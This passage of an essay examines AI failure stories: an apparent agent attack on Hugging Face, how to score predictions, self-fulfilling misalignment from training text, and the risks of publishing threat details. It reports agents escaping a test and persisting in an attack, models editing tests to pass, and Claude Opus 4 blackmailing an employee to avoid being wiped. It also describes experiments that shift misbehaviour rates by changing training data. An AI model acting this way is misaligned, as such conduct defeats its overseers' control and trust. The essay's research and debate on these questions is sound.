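Some commentators don't see the incident as an alignment failure. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would rather read something like a crash investigator's report than talk of excited agents sacrificing themselves. Better isolation would have prevented the attack, though sealing off the shared store wouldn't have been enough, because agents also left messages in at least two places on the open internet. A leaky test environment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them kept going after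 recognising that the attack was outside their task.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, gives a partial explanation, which is that very persistent models seem more likely to hack. OpenAI called one of the models "highly-persistent internal model". Persistence also makes these models useful, because they try every approach before giving up. On this explanation, an impossible task and great persistence were enough to lead the agents to hack, without any hidden ambition. None of the well-known stories from 2019 to 2022 depends on that combination.

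Cotra was more alarmed, and wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, starting from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. Cotra's judgement is about how fast things are moving, and doesn't mean the agents came close to taking over anything.

### What a fair score would need

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Toner (2026), a former member of its board, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. How much credit they deserve depends on what else would have counted as "like this". A model that copied itself to a rented server would probably have qualified, and so would one that stole a password or deleted its own logs. Christiano's stories could also have matched many different incidents. He wrote in 2019 that there is no clean line between a system that pursues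 a measure too well and one that has stopped pursuing it, so the Hugging Face agents could be counted as a match for either half of his post.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that training AI on human judgement leads to catastrophe, as in Christiano's stories, or that it produces sloppy software that companies will fix. If the first view made it 95% likely that AI systems would be gaming their tests by 2026, and the second made it 80% likely, then seeing them do it should raise the reader's confidence in the first view only from 50% to 54%.

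A precise prediction is more likely to fail, so it is stronger evidence when it succeeds. Suppose the rival to Kokotajlo's view was that training runs would keep growing quickly, and that a result within a factor of two of his compute figure was 60% likely on his view and 15% likely on the rival one. A result in that range would raise the probability of his view from 50% to 80%.

A large collection of stories also makes lucky matches likely. If each of forty stories independently had a 5% chance of resembling the year's most alarming incident by luck, at least one would match in 87% of years, and readers would remember the match.

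The people who notice the resemblance often know the stories well. Cotra wrote the story about Alex. Greenblatt cites both Cotra's story and Christiano's, and Redwood's podcast about the attack brought up both of Christiano's. Knowing the stories doesn't make their facts wrong, but a systems engineer with the same transcripts might have looked for different things.

A fair score would therefore need several things that nobody has yet combined:

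- **Claims that somebody fixes in advance.** Kokotajlo's account of 2024 mentions "Harris' election". Kamala Harris stood and lost, so the phrase is a miss if it means a victory and a remarkable hit if it means a candidacy. Spicer also had to decide what counted as a prediction. An AI model that Spicer tried as an assistant found two that Spicer had overlooked.
- **A comparison with what informed people expected.** Kokotajlo recalls acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him in 2021 that his story seemed about right. Spicer rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend behind it, but did so in 2025, knowing what had happened.
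- **One score for each separate idea.** Two of Spicer's three most impressive predictions were that nobody would train a much bigger model in 2024 and that the largest run would take 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The second largely follows from the first.
- **Separate marks for what happens and when.** Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for *AI 2027* by measuring how fast events were moving compared with the story, although they were grading their own work.
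- **A penalty for omissions**, such as the missing cyberattacks in Kokotajlo's 2026.
- **The forgotten stories.** Someone would have to grade every vignette from the AI Impacts workshops, including the one in which AI-made ideologies take over the universities.

Mechanisms without dates are harder to check, but Greenblatt has made one of them testable. In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the overselling and cheating would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like those in the account, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. Christiano's mechanism implies the same split, because companies can train away only the faults they can measure. If models are equally honest on both kinds of task by April 2027, that would count against the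 mechanism.

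## Could writing failure stories make failure more likely?

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public internet. That collection may well include LessWrong. If the collection contains many stories about AI assistants betraying their makers, the model might do the same when a company later sets it up as an AI assistant.

The people who asked for failure stories between 2019 and 2022 don't seem to have considered that the stories might make failure more likely. None of their best-known appeals mentions this risk, although GPT-3 had already shown how much a model could pick up from web text. The worry came up repeatedly on LessWrong in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Some users asked whether a friendly chatbot might turn on people because friendly robots in fiction so often do. *AI can exploit safety plans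 posted on the Internet* (Park, 2022) raised the related problem that AI systems would learn about researchers' plans for controlling them.

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued that training a powerful model to predict posts about AI with bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. He called this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. Kokotajlo agreed, but asked for a prominent disclaimer because he expected people to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who discussed the danger. Turner first replied that whether people should have written such text was an empirical question. He later added a note advising people to change how they train AI rather than stop talking about it.

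### What happens when the training text changes

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, describes an early experiment. Anthropic trained one version of Claude on invented documents claiming that Claude often "reward hacks", meaning it exploits flaws in how people score its work, and another on documents claiming that it never does. The first version cheated more on a task where cheating was tempting. Later training aimed at the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating.

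For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small by commercial standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers varied how much of this text was about AI and whether the AI in it behaved well.

They then gave the models thousands of questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. One question, based on *AI 2027*, put the model in Agent-4's position and let it choose whether to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. For some of the questions, the researchers had added AI-written documents about similar situations, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, to the training text. They added no such documents for the other questions, so that they could see whether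 any effect would spread to them.

| Training text | Bad choices on questions the added documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The third row is the closest to a test of failure stories, and the effect is small. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the extra text about treacherous AI moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. The extra text made no difference on questions that the added documents didn't cover.

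The second row is more worrying for people who write about AI risk, because removing text about AI cut bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, flattering or not, and flagged about 9% of the main training data. The result suggests that something in that discussion does harm, but it doesn't show whether the cause is failure stories, robots in films or something else.

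Tice and colleagues then trained all four models in the same way to act as assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given extra text about good AI. Even the model given extra text about bad AI did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that later training may remove bad behaviour more easily if a model is already familiar with it.

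That reassuring result depends on when the bad-AI text is added. When it was added only towards the end of the first stage of training, some of the increase in bad choices remained after the later training. An Alignment Forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that further training on harmless material partly undid the assistant training, and that models trained on extra text about bad AI then became more misaligned.

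The experiment has other limits. It tested models on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than working alone for hours. The team could afford only one run of each kind, and its assistant training was simpler than what the leading companies use.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

The objection reached the news in May 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes used blackmail in a fictional test. In one version, the model learns from emails that the employee about to wipe it is having an affair, and it threatens to expose him. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's new explanation for this behavior, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Euronews ran the claim as a headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible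 for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026).

*Teaching Claude Why*, the technical account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), is more careful. It mainly blames a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas the test had Claude acting on its own with software tools. In this account, Claude had little relevant training to draw on, so it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AI behaves. Kutasov and colleagues thought those expectations "most likely" came from science fiction. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name, which supports the general idea. But they didn't retrain the model without the science fiction, so how much it contributed remains a guess.

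They did test the effect of adding better stories. They generated fiction about AI systems behaving admirably, none of it specifically about blackmail, and combined it with documents about Claude's constitution. Training on this mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training by reward. This shows that stories can influence a model, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail, since good stories might help whatever the cause was.

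Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, brought misbehaviour close to zero on similar tests. This fits the AI Futures Project's main argument that later training matters more than what a model picks up from the internet. The group pointed out in 2025 that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not like the Terminator.

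But one reader had objected that a model may fall back on characters from its early training whenever a situation is too unlike its later training. Anthropic's account of the blackmail supports this objection. A takeover would probably also involve situations nobody had trained the model for, so the fallback matters even if it rarely shows up in ordinary use. Turner was still cautious, calling self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

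### How much could forty posts matter?

If the forty or so posts on LessWrong's list of concrete stories average 5,000 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens, they total about 280,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added around 5 billion tokens about badly behaved AI, nearly 18,000 times as many, which produced a change of six percentage points. The AI Futures Project called its own writing "a drop in the ocean" compared with the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AI.

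But the way text is used in training also matters. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 14 million tokens of fiction, equal to about 2,000 posts of that length, noticeably changed Claude's behaviour because the company used them in a separate, concentrated stage of training. Forum posts scattered across the web don't get a separate stage.

Text about a particular model may also have an unusually strong effect. A comment under Turner's post quotes Anthropic's report that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes repeated details from the fictional scenarios in one of the company's published experiments, such as Jones Foods, an invented chicken company supposedly involved in its training. An expert told the AI Futures Project that such papers were more of a concern than stories about AI in general, because a later model might identify with the one in the text. Story writers can reduce this risk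 by inventing names, as *AI 2027* does with Agent-4, and this makes their stories only slightly less concrete.

A popular story also prompts others to write far more text than the story itself contains. *AI 2027* had an audience of millions, and each review or summary of it is another document about a treacherous AI. Research on self-fulfilling misalignment adds more such documents. Tice and colleagues released about 11 billion tokens of invented documents, roughly half of them about AI behaving badly, which must be far more than the forums' story writers ever produced.

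In a comment on Turner's post, Martin Randall argued that it is hard to imagine how writing failure stories could have been a mistake. If ordinary web text can't make AI dangerous, the stories did no harm. If it can, people need to know, and they can't discuss it without describing dangerous AI. Silence would help only if stories about bad AI were the only harmful kind of text, and it has been too late to avoid such stories since *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

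This argument is slightly overstated, because the effect may grow with the amount of text, and a famous film doesn't make every later story harmless. But even if writers stopped writing these stories, journalists would keep reporting real incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Changing the data instead

Developers can remove text about dangerous AI before training. In 2023 Beren Millidge proposed a crude version of this in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, suggesting that developers leave out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and machine-learning papers. Millidge mainly wanted to keep models from learning how they work and how people control them.

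The drawback of such filtering is that a model that knows little about how AI goes wrong would be a poor assistant to alignment researchers and adviser to governments. One researcher on *Alignment Pretraining* gave this as a reason the team didn't expect to recommend filtering, even though it had reduced bad choices.

Filters can also miss the text that matters. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Owain Evans described training a model on harmless facts about one person, such as a favourite soup or composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him, even though no single fact would have worried a safety reviewer.

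Writers can mark their work for exclusion from training data by adding a canary string, a unique code that developers can search for, or they can configure a website to block the programs that collect the data. A canary string works only if each developer chooses to exclude text that contains it. It is also less effective for widely read stories, because other people quote and summarise them without copying the code.

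Adding text about well-behaved AI has the best evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to stop writing failure stories. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, it reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%, but lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. In many of the added documents, an AI considers doing something harmful, explains why it shouldn't, and decides against it. These documents begin much like failure stories but end differently, so the two kinds of writing may be less opposed than the objection suggests.

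People have started producing such text on purpose. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* describes Hyperstition, a project that writes stories about good AI with help from a $5,000 grant from Scott Alexander's blog. Alexander was involved in the AI Futures Project's sceptical reply in June 2025 but had become less sceptical by the time of the grant in October.

Neither Anthropic nor Tice's team has shown that good stories would restrain a much more capable model. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The AI Futures Project thought that if a superintelligent AI's safety ever depended on what it happened to read, people would already have failed. They would have built an AI that could take its goals from anything ever written, and asking people to avoid certain topics would be a poor safeguard.

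### Details that could help an attacker

A second objection is that failure stories could help human readers cause harm. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post, describes a future in which AI makes science so easy that someone with little expertise can carry out a catastrophic terrorist attack. The scenario assumes that scientific knowledge helps attackers more than defenders, and that an attacker could learn enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The author suspects that both assumptions are true, but withholds the details as "on-net harmful to discuss further".

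A sceptic would most want to question those two assumptions. Elsewhere, the post recommends having a concrete scenario in mind, and its own scenarios are meant to help readers notice where they disagree. But this scenario gives readers who disagree little to work with.

Most of what makes a story concrete isn't dangerous. A story about misuse can describe an invented company, a manager who postponed a safety test to meet a launch date, and a regulator with two inspectors for the whole industry. Readers can object to any of these details without learning how the attack works, but they can't judge whether it would work. The person who asked the Effective Altruism Forum for tangible examples in 2024 wanted to know how the AI physically hurt people, and would probably find a story that left this out unsatisfying.

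Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible. In computer security, researchers often report a flaw to the software's maker before telling the public, so that the maker can fix it. A story about an AI company that never reads its own security logs could likewise go to the company first, because the company can start reading them. If nobody can fix a weakness soon, the case for leaving it out of a story is much stronger.

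*Consider keeping your threat models private*, prompted by Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, argues for sharing accounts of AI threats privately. But outsiders then have to trust the people who have seen the accounts. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report suggested that a version with details left out can be too reassuring. Showing the details to independent reviewers who can publish their conclusions is a reasonable compromise, but few people who write stories on a forum have access to such reviewers.

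Park's concern about AI as a reader also proved realistic, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face used the published paper about their test. Tice and colleagues generally prefer adding text to removing it, but they think filtering may still be worthwhile for details such as how companies monitor a model's reasoning. Failure stories rarely need that much technical detail. Keeping all safety research off the internet would be far more disruptive, because researchers use public posts to coordinate and to attract newcomers.

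### Stories about a race

A third objection is that stories about rivals racing to build powerful AI may encourage people to race. The evidence for this is thin. One example suggested in the LessWrong discussion *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* is *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's long essay about the near future of AI. Another is Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which describes how competition leads everyone to sacrifice what they value. The claim is that it influenced several leading AI companies and so helped bring about what it warned of. Neither suggestion includes an example of a decision that the essay changed.

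The mechanism is still plausible. A reader of *AI 2027* could conclude that pausing means losing to China, which was also Vance's worry. But the argument was common before *AI 2027* came out, and companies and governments have strong commercial and military reasons to compete regardless of what anyone writes.

The best reply is that these stories mostly show racing as a mistake, as the darker ending of *AI 2027* does. The warning works only if readers believe that powerful AI is coming soon and that its makers may lose control of it. Someone who accepts the first claim but doubts the second will see an enormous prize, a rival close behind, and so a reason to race. To discourage a race, a writer has to make the loss of control at least as convincing as the AI's power, and the loss of control is usually harder to write.
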